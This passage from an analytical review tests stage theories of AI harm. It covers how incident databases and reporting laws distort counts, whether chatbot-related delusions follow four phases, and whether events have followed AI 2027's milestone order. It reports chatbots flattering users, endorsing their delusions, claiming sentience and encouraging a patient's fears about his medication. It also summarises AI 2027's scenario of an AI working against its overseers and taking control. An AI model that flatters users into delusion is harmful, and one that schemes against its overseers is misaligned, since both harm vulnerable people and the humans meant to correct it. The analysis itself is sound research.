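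Differences at each filter multiply into a much larger difference in coverage. An event with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of entering the database, while an event with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance. The database would then record the first kind of event at 34 times the rate of the second.

A fatal crash of a driverless car passes these filters easily, because regulators investigate it and journalists report it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. That pattern may never become public, even if it harms thousands of people.

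Incident counts underrepresent slow harms the most. In Jiao and colleagues' collection, the most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. They caution that this ranking reflects public reporting. A fake nude image gives a school or the police something definite to respond to, while a child's dependence on a chatbot grows in private and may never produce an event that anyone could report.

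This is a serious problem for stage theories because the early stages they describe are often slow and private, while the last stages are dramatic. A database will therefore tend to include the last stages but not the early ones.

Companies could fill some of the gaps, but rarely do. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 AIID incidents and found that only 48 had a recorded public response, such as a statement from the developer. They argue that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for learning what caused them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their comparison.

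### Dividing incidents by usage

A rising count may also reflect only the growing use of AI. Two groups have tried to correct for this.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded badly to people in the United States who sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to all chatbots. They estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024, about 2.4 million of which got an undesired response, and 12 million in 2025, about 4 million of which did. The number of conversations with an undesired response therefore grew about 1.7 times, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

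This fall comes from OpenAI's own test results. Mengesha and colleagues had no separate count of harmful conversations. They multiplied the total by the share of undesired responses in those tests, so dividing by the total again gives back that share. The fall shows that newer models did better in the tests, which used especially difficult conversations, but not how often real conversations went wrong or whether other companies' chatbots also improved. Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence as medium. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at 59%.

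*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. The incident index draws on AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines the number of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

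The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that Trout and colleagues calculated by leaving out one or two of the data series. But this check cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. If journalists lose interest in AI failures as these become routine, AIID entries per use will fall even if the systems are no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing. The companies' disclosures have other problems, since they include banned accounts and content removed before it did any harm. When Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, while the main index fell by an average of about 56% a year.

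Growing use can also make harms appear to progress from minor to severe. Trout and colleagues write that the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Suppose one use in a million causes a minor harm and one in a billion causes a death, and these rates never change. With 100 million uses in a year, one would expect 100 minor harms and probably no deaths. After 19-fold growth, the expected numbers would be 1,900 minor harms and about two deaths. The deaths would appear later only because they are rarer. Trout and colleagues may still be right that more capable systems can do more damage, but the order of the incidents is not good evidence for it.

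### What reporting laws make public

Laws that require companies to report incidents could remove some of these filters, but so far they have added little to the public record. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents with "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish these reports.

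California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires incident reports from only a handful of leading developers, and only about catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. It does not require the reports to be made public. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

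Even if these reports were published, they would not be enough to test a sequence. The laws cover serious events, so the reports could show the last stage of a process but not the minor failures that may have come before it. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous system modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. If companies also reported minor failures to it, researchers could begin to see how often serious ones follow.

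Financial filings are one of the few public sources that companies must produce by law. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, for half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as damage to the information ecosystem. This means that investors, like journalists, hear little about harms that develop slowly and affect many people.

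### Bounds when most events go unreported

Incomplete data can still rule out some accounts of what happened. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest that researchers could apply the economist Charles Manski's method of partial identification to incident databases. Researchers using this method work out every answer that the missing values could produce, rather than guess those values.

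Suppose that a database receives 100 reports in one year and 300 in the next, and that people report between 1% and 3% of events in each year. There were then between 3,333 and 10,000 events in the first year and between 10,000 and 30,000 in the second. The growth in events is:

true growth = (reports in year 2 / reports in year 1) × (share reported in year 1 / share reported in year 2)

The threefold rise in reports is consistent with anything from no growth in events to ninefold growth. Events did not grow if people reported 1% of them in the first year and 3% in the second (3 × 1/3 = 1), but grew ninefold if people reported 3% and then 1% (3 × 3 = 9). If use of AI quadrupled over the same period, the harm per use may have fallen by as much as three-quarters, or it may have more than doubled.

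Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how the share of events reported changed, and the share itself matters less. If it stayed the same, the true growth was threefold whether people reported 1%, 3% or half of all events. If it rose or fell by a factor of at most 1.2, the growth was between 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as the biases stay stable. Such stability is unlikely when public interest in AI is changing quickly. A researcher could check by sampling events from another source, such as court records, and counting how many from each year appear in the database.

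Comparisons between stages are even less certain, because people report a far larger share of severe events than of minor ones. Suppose a database contains 1,000 minor failures and 10 deaths, or one death for every 100 minor failures. If people report half of the deaths but only 1% to 3% of the minor failures, the true ratio is one death for every 1,667 to 5,000 minor failures.

The same method works for the order of events. Suppose researchers study 100 cases of serious harm but can establish the order in only 60, and the early stage came first in 54 of those. The other 40 might all have followed the expected order, or none of them might have. The true share among all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and is not necessarily the 90% found in the 60 known cases. That range includes the 80% rate at which the imaginary agents' independent mistakes came in the expected order.

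## Do chatbot-related delusions develop in four phases?

Au Yeung and colleagues proposed that chatbot-related delusions develop in four phases: mundane use, early delusion, a fixed belief accompanied by isolation, and action on the belief. This account is easier to test than most accounts of AI risk because chatbot users leave a written record of their conversations, so researchers can often check the order of events without relying on memory or news reports. Researchers have since studied chat logs, patient records and surveys, but none of these studies has followed ordinary users over time to see who enters each phase and in what order.

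There was little evidence for the phases from the start. They were based on a review of 17 cases reported in the media, which sorted delusions by theme, such as a spiritual awakening, a sentient or godlike AI, or a romance with the chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues added the division into phases themselves. Joshua Au Yeung is also joint first author of *An Echo Chamber of One*, which describes a gradual spiral instead.

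### What scripted conversations can test

The original experiment did find a problem with chatbots. On a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it), the eight models averaged 0.91. They urged the user to seek help in only 37% of the turns scored for this, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user hinted at a dangerous plan than when they stated it openly.

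But the scripts set the whole progression, so the experiment could not test the order of the phases. The imaginary user's belief became fixed on the seventh turn even if the chatbot had challenged it on the previous three turns. So the results also cannot show whether a chatbot's answers in one phase affect a person's chance of reaching the next, which a company would need to know to prevent harm.

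In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) used a longer script with the same limitation. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary man who progresses from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat his messages as signs of a mental health problem on day 3, Claude Opus 4.1 began on day 21, and four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant treated them this way consistently from day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot.

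The two scripts also differ on when isolation begins. The man in the 30-day script presents himself as isolated and short of sleep while his suspicions are still growing. In the 12-turn scripts, the user withdraws from other people only as the delusion becomes fixed. Both teams modelled their scripts on reported cases, so those cases evidently do not establish at what stage isolation begins.

### Chat logs from 19 users

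The most detailed evidence about real conversations comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey the team advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them.

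The team left out eight logs that were not in English, some that were hard to process, and any that showed no signs of delusion. Leaving out the last group is selection on the outcome, so the remaining logs cannot be used to estimate how many users reach an early phase and go no further.

Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for features of a message, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to apply them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

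The clearest results about timing come from within conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have talked longer and become romantic.

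These patterns cover minutes or hours, whereas the phases may take months. The 11 logs with usable dates each span 346 to 1,006 days. Five others consist of a single conversation, so they don't show how the person had used chatbots before.

The team's short summaries of each case suggest that the phases sometimes appear in the longer histories. One user began by asking for career advice, came to rely on the chatbot for discussing spiritual life and romance, and then planned a wedding with one of its characters. This fits the phases well, apart from isolation, which the summary does not mention. But few summaries mention an ordinary task at the start. Some begin with science fiction, sexual role-play, or a discussion of trauma and prophecies. The summaries are only a few sentences long and describe what went wrong, so they may omit months of routine use.

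A stricter test would compare when each user first expressed isolation, first endorsed a delusion and first proposed to act on it. Moore and colleagues had codes for isolation and delusion, but they analysed individual messages, not the order in which these first appeared. Their automatic labels would also be too unreliable to establish that order. In a check on randomly chosen messages, the model wrongly applied a code to 30 of the 255 messages that did not match it. At that rate, it would probably mislabel at least one of a user's first six messages, making a delusion appear to start far too early. To avoid this, people would have to read the early messages.

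### Gradual influence or a change of phase

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to study how delusional messages influence later ones. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further ones more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. For an average user, the model is:

log-odds that the user's next message is delusional = baseline + 1.25 × *C* + 1.01 × *H*

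Here *C* is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *H* is the remaining influence of the user's own. A chatbot message loses half its influence on the user after 0.8 user turns, and a user message loses half after 2.4. If new delusional messages arrive before the old ones have faded, their influence accumulates.

This model fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it.

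These results support a feedback loop between user and chatbot, which Au Yeung and colleagues place in the early delusion phase. But they do not support separate phases. The numbers 1.25 and 1.01 stay the same throughout a user's history, as they would in a continuum theory. If a belief becomes fixed at some point, the chatbot's influence might fall sharply there, because the user no longer needs its agreement. Researchers could test this by letting the numbers change at that point and checking whether the model fits better. Mehta and colleagues did not make this comparison, and their labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how firmly the user believes it.

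They also caution that influence in this statistical sense does not prove causation. A user who has not slept might write several increasingly strange messages in a row, and the chatbot's replies would then help predict the later messages even if the replies had no effect on the user.

A gradual process is also plausible in theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its user. Even this user can become confident in a false belief. If ordinary belief updating can produce a spiral, we don't need to assume that the user crosses a boundary between phases.

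### How the cases begin

Mundane use is the best-supported phase. The same paper describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and later went through a delusional episode. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people from an online community for those who had experienced such spirals. They often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive joint projects. Several came to believe the chatbot was sentient, and some acted on their ideas, for instance by pursuing patents.

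This is roughly the proposed order, but the starting point is weak evidence for it, because most people first use a chatbot for something ordinary. Suppose 95% of cases would begin with ordinary use if the phases are real, and 90% if they are not. Each case that begins this way then favors the phases by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

The Human Line Project also supplied the largest collection of reports. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the project's website, about half from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102. The median length was 12 months for chatbot use and 4 months for symptoms, which suggests that chatbot use usually came first. However, fewer than half of the reports gave either figure, and someone who had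 used a chatbot harmlessly for eight months before falling ill would fit the same pattern.

Social isolation appeared as an undated outcome in 57% of the accounts. Morrin and colleagues also found that companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. Some of these people may therefore have been lonely before they had any delusion, which would reverse part of the proposed order.

### Patient records, a survey and OpenAI's estimate

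Four sources count cases within a known population. Olsen and colleagues searched the records of a large psychiatric service in Denmark for signs that chatbots had harmed patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises their study. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux) reports a survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

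| Source | Population | Result | Which came first, heavy use or symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 38 apparently harmed by chatbot use | Not systematically recorded |
| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 28 whose psychosis chatbot use had worsened | Partly recorded, through clinicians' notes |
| Buck and Maheux | 1,003 young adults, of whom 952 gave usable answers | Heavy use more common among those at elevated risk of psychosis | Not recorded |
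| OpenAI | About 800 million weekly users | 0.07% with possible signs in a given week | Not recorded |

Delusions were the main problem in the Danish figure, but the 38 patients also included people with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The reviewers had only what clinicians happened to write down about chatbots, so they probably missed cases, and they could not reconstruct how each patient's use had developed.

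The Vanderbilt study comes closest to recording the order of events. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot was an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients. They judged it a "catalyst", meaning that it brought on new symptoms in someone who had been healthy, in only 3. In 6 others, the AI was mainly the subject of the delusion. If these judgements are right, most of the patients already had symptoms, which the chatbot made worse. That does not fit well with a sequence in which delusion grows out of mundane use, although the earlier symptoms may not always have been delusions.

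Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. This difference could support the phases, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so a first psychotic episode was not necessarily a first mental illness. Clinicians may also ask more about the daily life of someone who has just become psychotic, and so hear more about chatbots.

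Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. This agreement means little, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and depends on whether a clinician mentioned AI in the notes.

Buck and Maheux found that 22.0% of the AI users at elevated risk of psychosis used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those at low risk. They measured chatbot use and psychosis risk at the same time, in July 2025, so heavy use may have increased the symptoms, people with symptoms may have sought out chatbots, or loneliness may have led to both.

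Their survey also suggests that something like an early delusion is common. Between 13% and 31% of the people at elevated risk agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI. Far fewer people develop a psychotic disorder in any year, so most of those who agreed will probably never reach the later phases.

*An Echo Chamber of One* calculates that OpenAI's 0.07% corresponds to about 560,000 people a week. Nobody outside the company has checked the percentage, and it does not distinguish people whose delusions developed through ChatGPT from people who were already ill and happened to use it.

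### How many cases would occur by coincidence?

About 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If a billion people use chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on psychosis, the expected number of new cases among them is:

1,000,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 270,000 a year

That is about 740 a day. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, fewer than would occur by coincidence in a single day. The true number of coincidental cases may be higher, since young adults are more likely both to develop psychosis and to use chatbots. Many of these people would probably have delusions that involve a chatbot, just as patients have long had delusions about radio and television.

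OpenAI's estimate does not show an excess either. The number of people ill at any one time is roughly the number of new cases a year multiplied by the average length of the illness in years. Among 800 million users, one would expect 216,000 new cases a year. If people showed signs of illness for an average of 2.6 years, about 560,000 would show them at any one time, which is OpenAI's figure. Psychotic disorders often last that long or return. The comparison is rough because OpenAI also counted mania and could detect only symptoms that people revealed in their chats.

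A real excess could also be hard to see. Suppose that 100 million of the billion users are heavy users, and that chatbots cause one extra case of psychosis a year for every 10,000 of them. The resulting 10,000 extra cases would raise the yearly total from 270,000 to 280,000, an increase of less than 4% that could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Among heavy users, however, the rate would rise from 27 to 37 per 100,000, or by 37%.

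Even a 37% difference between heavy users and everyone else would not show that chatbots were the cause. Buck and Maheux's results suggest that people already at risk of psychosis are more likely to be heavy users. Heavy use may also be an early symptom, since someone becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Researchers would need to measure people's risk before their use increased, and then see whether those who became heavy users fell ill more often than similar people whose use stayed lower.

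Changes that a company makes for all its users at once offer a better test, because no individual's illness can affect their timing. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, too sycophantic. The same month, it introduced memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their reports mostly began between April and September 2025.

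This timing is suggestive, but only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date. The website began collecting reports in August 2025, so people with recent problems may have been more likely to respond. Chatbot use was also growing. Health records would provide much stronger evidence if they showed that new cases of psychosis rose after April 2025 among ChatGPT users but not among similar people who used other chatbots.

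### New-onset cases with chat logs

The best evidence that a chatbot can help bring on a delusion comes from individual cases in which doctors read the conversations. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours awake on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions and partly to find out whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself.

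She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her she was not crazy. Several hours later, doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital with delusions that she could communicate with him. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion form.

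The case is better evidence for the feedback loop than for the phases. Everyday use and the search for her brother began at about the same time, and the whole episode took a day or two. The report does not describe any withdrawal from other people before she became ill. A stage theory can allow someone to move this fast, but the phases overlap so much here that the case provides little evidence that they are distinct.

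Her relapse three months later makes the chatbot's role less clear. She had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and slept little because of air travel. The delusion about her brother returned, this time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Sleep loss and stimulant use preceded both episodes. These factors may have caused her long nights with the chatbot as well as her psychosis, though the chatbot could still have made the first episode worse.

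Other cases vary widely in speed and order. Abesadze and colleagues cite a review of media reports in which harm occurred after anywhere from less than 48 hours to months of use. They also describe a 19-year-old man who spent more and more time with a chatbot over several weeks while doctors were already treating him for a first psychotic episode. The chatbot encouraged his fears about his medication, which he then failed to take. In his case, at least part of the growing dependence on the chatbot came after the psychosis began, although the chatbot still did harm.

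### What would refute the phases, and what would refute only their order

Some of the order of the phases is true by definition, because a belief has to exist before it can become fixed, and nobody can act on a delusion before having one. The order could be wrong only in claiming that mundane chatbot use comes before the delusion and that isolation comes after the delusion begins. Different findings would count against the separate claim that the phases are distinct.

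| Finding, if it held in most cases | Are the phases distinct? | Is the order right? |
|---|---|---|
| People withdraw from others before they have any delusional idea | No effect | Counts against |
| Delusions begin before people use a chatbot | No effect | Counts against |
| Conviction rises steadily, and the same factors increase it throughout | Counts against | No effect |
| The same help works equally well for early and fixed delusions | Counts against | No effect |
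| People with an early delusion usually recover without reaching a later phase | No effect | No effect |
| Taking away the chatbot makes no difference to the illness | No effect | No effect |

The last finding would be evidence against the idea that chatbots cause delusions, but people could still pass through distinct phases in the proposed order. A chatbot could also cause delusions gradually, without distinct phases.

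The evidence against the proposed order of the phases is modest. The Vanderbilt notes and the 19-year-old's case suggest that symptoms often come before harmful chatbot use, but both come from psychiatric care, where people with earlier illness are easy to find. The evidence on whether the phases are distinct is even weaker, because nobody has compared what moves people from one phase to the next.

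Researchers cannot ethically encourage delusions to see how they develop, but they could compare ways of helping people who already have them, much as Weinstein's team compared interventions for householders at risk from radon. They might randomly assign users who show signs of delusion either to a chatbot that questions the belief or to quick contact with a clinician. If questioning helped people with early delusions but not those with fixed ones, while clinicians helped both, that would be good evidence of a boundary between the two phases. If both kinds of help became less effective as conviction rose, a continuum theory would explain the results just as well.

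## Have events followed the order that AI 2027 predicted?

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the four accounts and the only one with a date for nearly every step. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and its last milestone falls in December 2027. By December 2026, 20 of the 32 months between those dates had passed, which is enough to compare the early steps with what happened.

### The chain of milestones

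The scenario follows OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, as it builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The table gives the main steps and the reason each is supposed to lead to the next.

| Milestone | Predicted date | Speed of algorithmic research | Claimed link to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that use a computer, but unreliably | Mid-2025 | Not given | OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research |
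| Agent-1 automates much of coding | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | Faster research helps OpenBrain train Agent-2 |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Not given | China is still behind, so it steals Agent-2, and the US becomes less willing to slow down |
| Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers and hackers | Early 2027 | 3 times | Thousands of copies find better ways for models to reason and learn |
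| Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times | It builds training environments that teach research judgement |
| Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | August or September 2027 | 50 times | It designs a successor to serve its own goals |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Not given | It takes control, unless people have slowed down in time |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers only algorithms, meaning better training methods, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, so when algorithmic research runs ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

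Most of the chain depends on one feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted gradual improvement in 2025 and 2026, and a substantial boost to research only in 2027. The forecasters were more confident about the first two years, where they mostly extended existing trends. For 2027, they thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

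After the earlier steps, the takeover still depends on a human decision. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against them. AI 2027 has one ending for each decision.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026 the forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with the real figures. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, which works roughly like this:

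pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change really took

If AI 2027 predicted that a change would take six months and it took eight, progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI making about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Coding benchmarks were behind. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%.

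The 65% depends on how one takes the average. The AI Futures Project grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arises because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight must have averaged only 53% for the mean to come out at 75%:

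(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1.00) / 8 ≈ 0.53

The forecasters were right to prefer the lower figure. Companies plan data centres well before they open, so the growth of computing power is relatively easy to predict. The forecasters were most unsure how capable a given amount of computing power would make a model, and seven correct predictions about chips provide little evidence about that.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of 75%. They had also dropped two sets of predictions from the list: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had come out badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had come out well. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from faster progress and how much from the new list.

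### Why a pace cannot reveal a wrong order

The forecasters used the pace to move their dates:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. Every other milestone is rescheduled by dividing its interval by the same number, so the new timeline necessarily keeps the original order.

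An average pace can hide milestones arriving out of order. Suppose that milestone X was due after 12 months and arrived after 24, while milestone Y was due after 24 months and arrived after 16. Their paces are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so events would seem to be on schedule even though Y came before X.

The forecasters' own revisions have also moved the milestones' dates by years without changing their order. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company with such a system would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

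### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

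The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

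If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times because the estimates are uncertain.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or about 4 to 9 times.
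3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. This is close to Cotra's estimate, though people may overestimate how much their tools help them.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as normal, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. A cruder calculation gives a smaller lead. If half of progress comes from algorithms, algorithmic research must run at 2.4 times its normal speed to produce that overall rate. The scenario reaches that level around January 2027, two or three months after METR's assessment. By either calculation, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research seems to have started early. Three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast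 had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

Other companies' experience is less clear. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

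Google's October report matters more for the theory than another missed date would. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up because coding is automated. If one company automated most of its coding and its research did not get noticeably faster, then automating coding is not enough to speed up research.

In the scenario, AI masters coding before research judgement. OpenAI's figures give some reason to question that order, since its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In August, Lifland and colleagues also cited an unpublished evaluation in which an Anthropic model matched human experts at research judgement, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If that result holds more widely, AI may acquire much of a researcher's judgement before it can do all of a programmer's job, and the superhuman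 coder and superhuman researcher stages would be much less distinct than the scenario suggests.

### Are risks arriving before capabilities?

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In April 2026 its maintainer rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. So 27 were on track or better, which is 61% of the 44 testable predictions. This score is hard to interpret because the 13 "emerging" predictions count neither for the scenario nor against it.

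The maintainer noticed that most predicted capabilities were behind schedule, while many predicted developments in safety, security and government were on schedule or early. The maintainer concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that should have produced them. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The scenario has nothing comparable until Agent-2, in early 2027.

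This conclusion confuses being early with being out of order. Suppose a scenario puts A in March, B in June and C in September, and C happens in July, after A and B. C is two months early, but the order is right. The sequence would have failed only if C had come before B.

Based on the tracker's evidence, the clearest example of a capability arriving later than AI 2027 predicted is the SWE-bench score, which was due in mid-2025. The clearest example of a risk arriving earlier than predicted is hacking, which was due in early 2027. The predicted gap of about a year and a half between them nearly vanished, but that does not mean that hacking came first.

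Expert-level hacking does seem to have arrived before the predicted speed-up in research. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI was probably not yet making algorithmic research 50% faster, a step that the scenario puts a year earlier than Agent-2. But hacking is also a capability, and it developed as a side effect of training the model to code and reason, so it is more accurate to say that one capability developed ahead of another. A company that was relying on faster research as its warning to prepare for expert-level AI hacking would still have prepared too late.

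### Counting the pairs

A simple way to test the whole sequence is to compare the milestones two at a time and count how many pairs happened in the predicted order. The table lists nine milestones and when each happened, if it has.

| Milestone | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable computer-using agents go on sale | Mid-2025 | July 2025 |
| A model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
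| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | Late 2025 |
| AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster | Early 2026 | Between May and October 2026 |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Not yet |
| A model nearly matches the best human hackers | Early 2027 | April 2026 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not yet |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Not yet |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Not yet |

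Some of these dates involve judgement, and the one for faster research is an estimate. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% speeds up overall progress by about 25%. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues put the overall speedup at 20% in May and 70% by the autumn. China's merger counts as "not yet" because the forecasters saw no sign of it in August and Chinese companies were still competing in the autumn.

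The order of two milestones is known once one of them has happened, even if the other has not. If neither has happened, the pair cannot be judged yet. Leaving out milestones that have not happened would hide cases like China's merger, which has not happened even though a milestone that AI 2027 placed after it has.

Nine milestones make 36 pairs:

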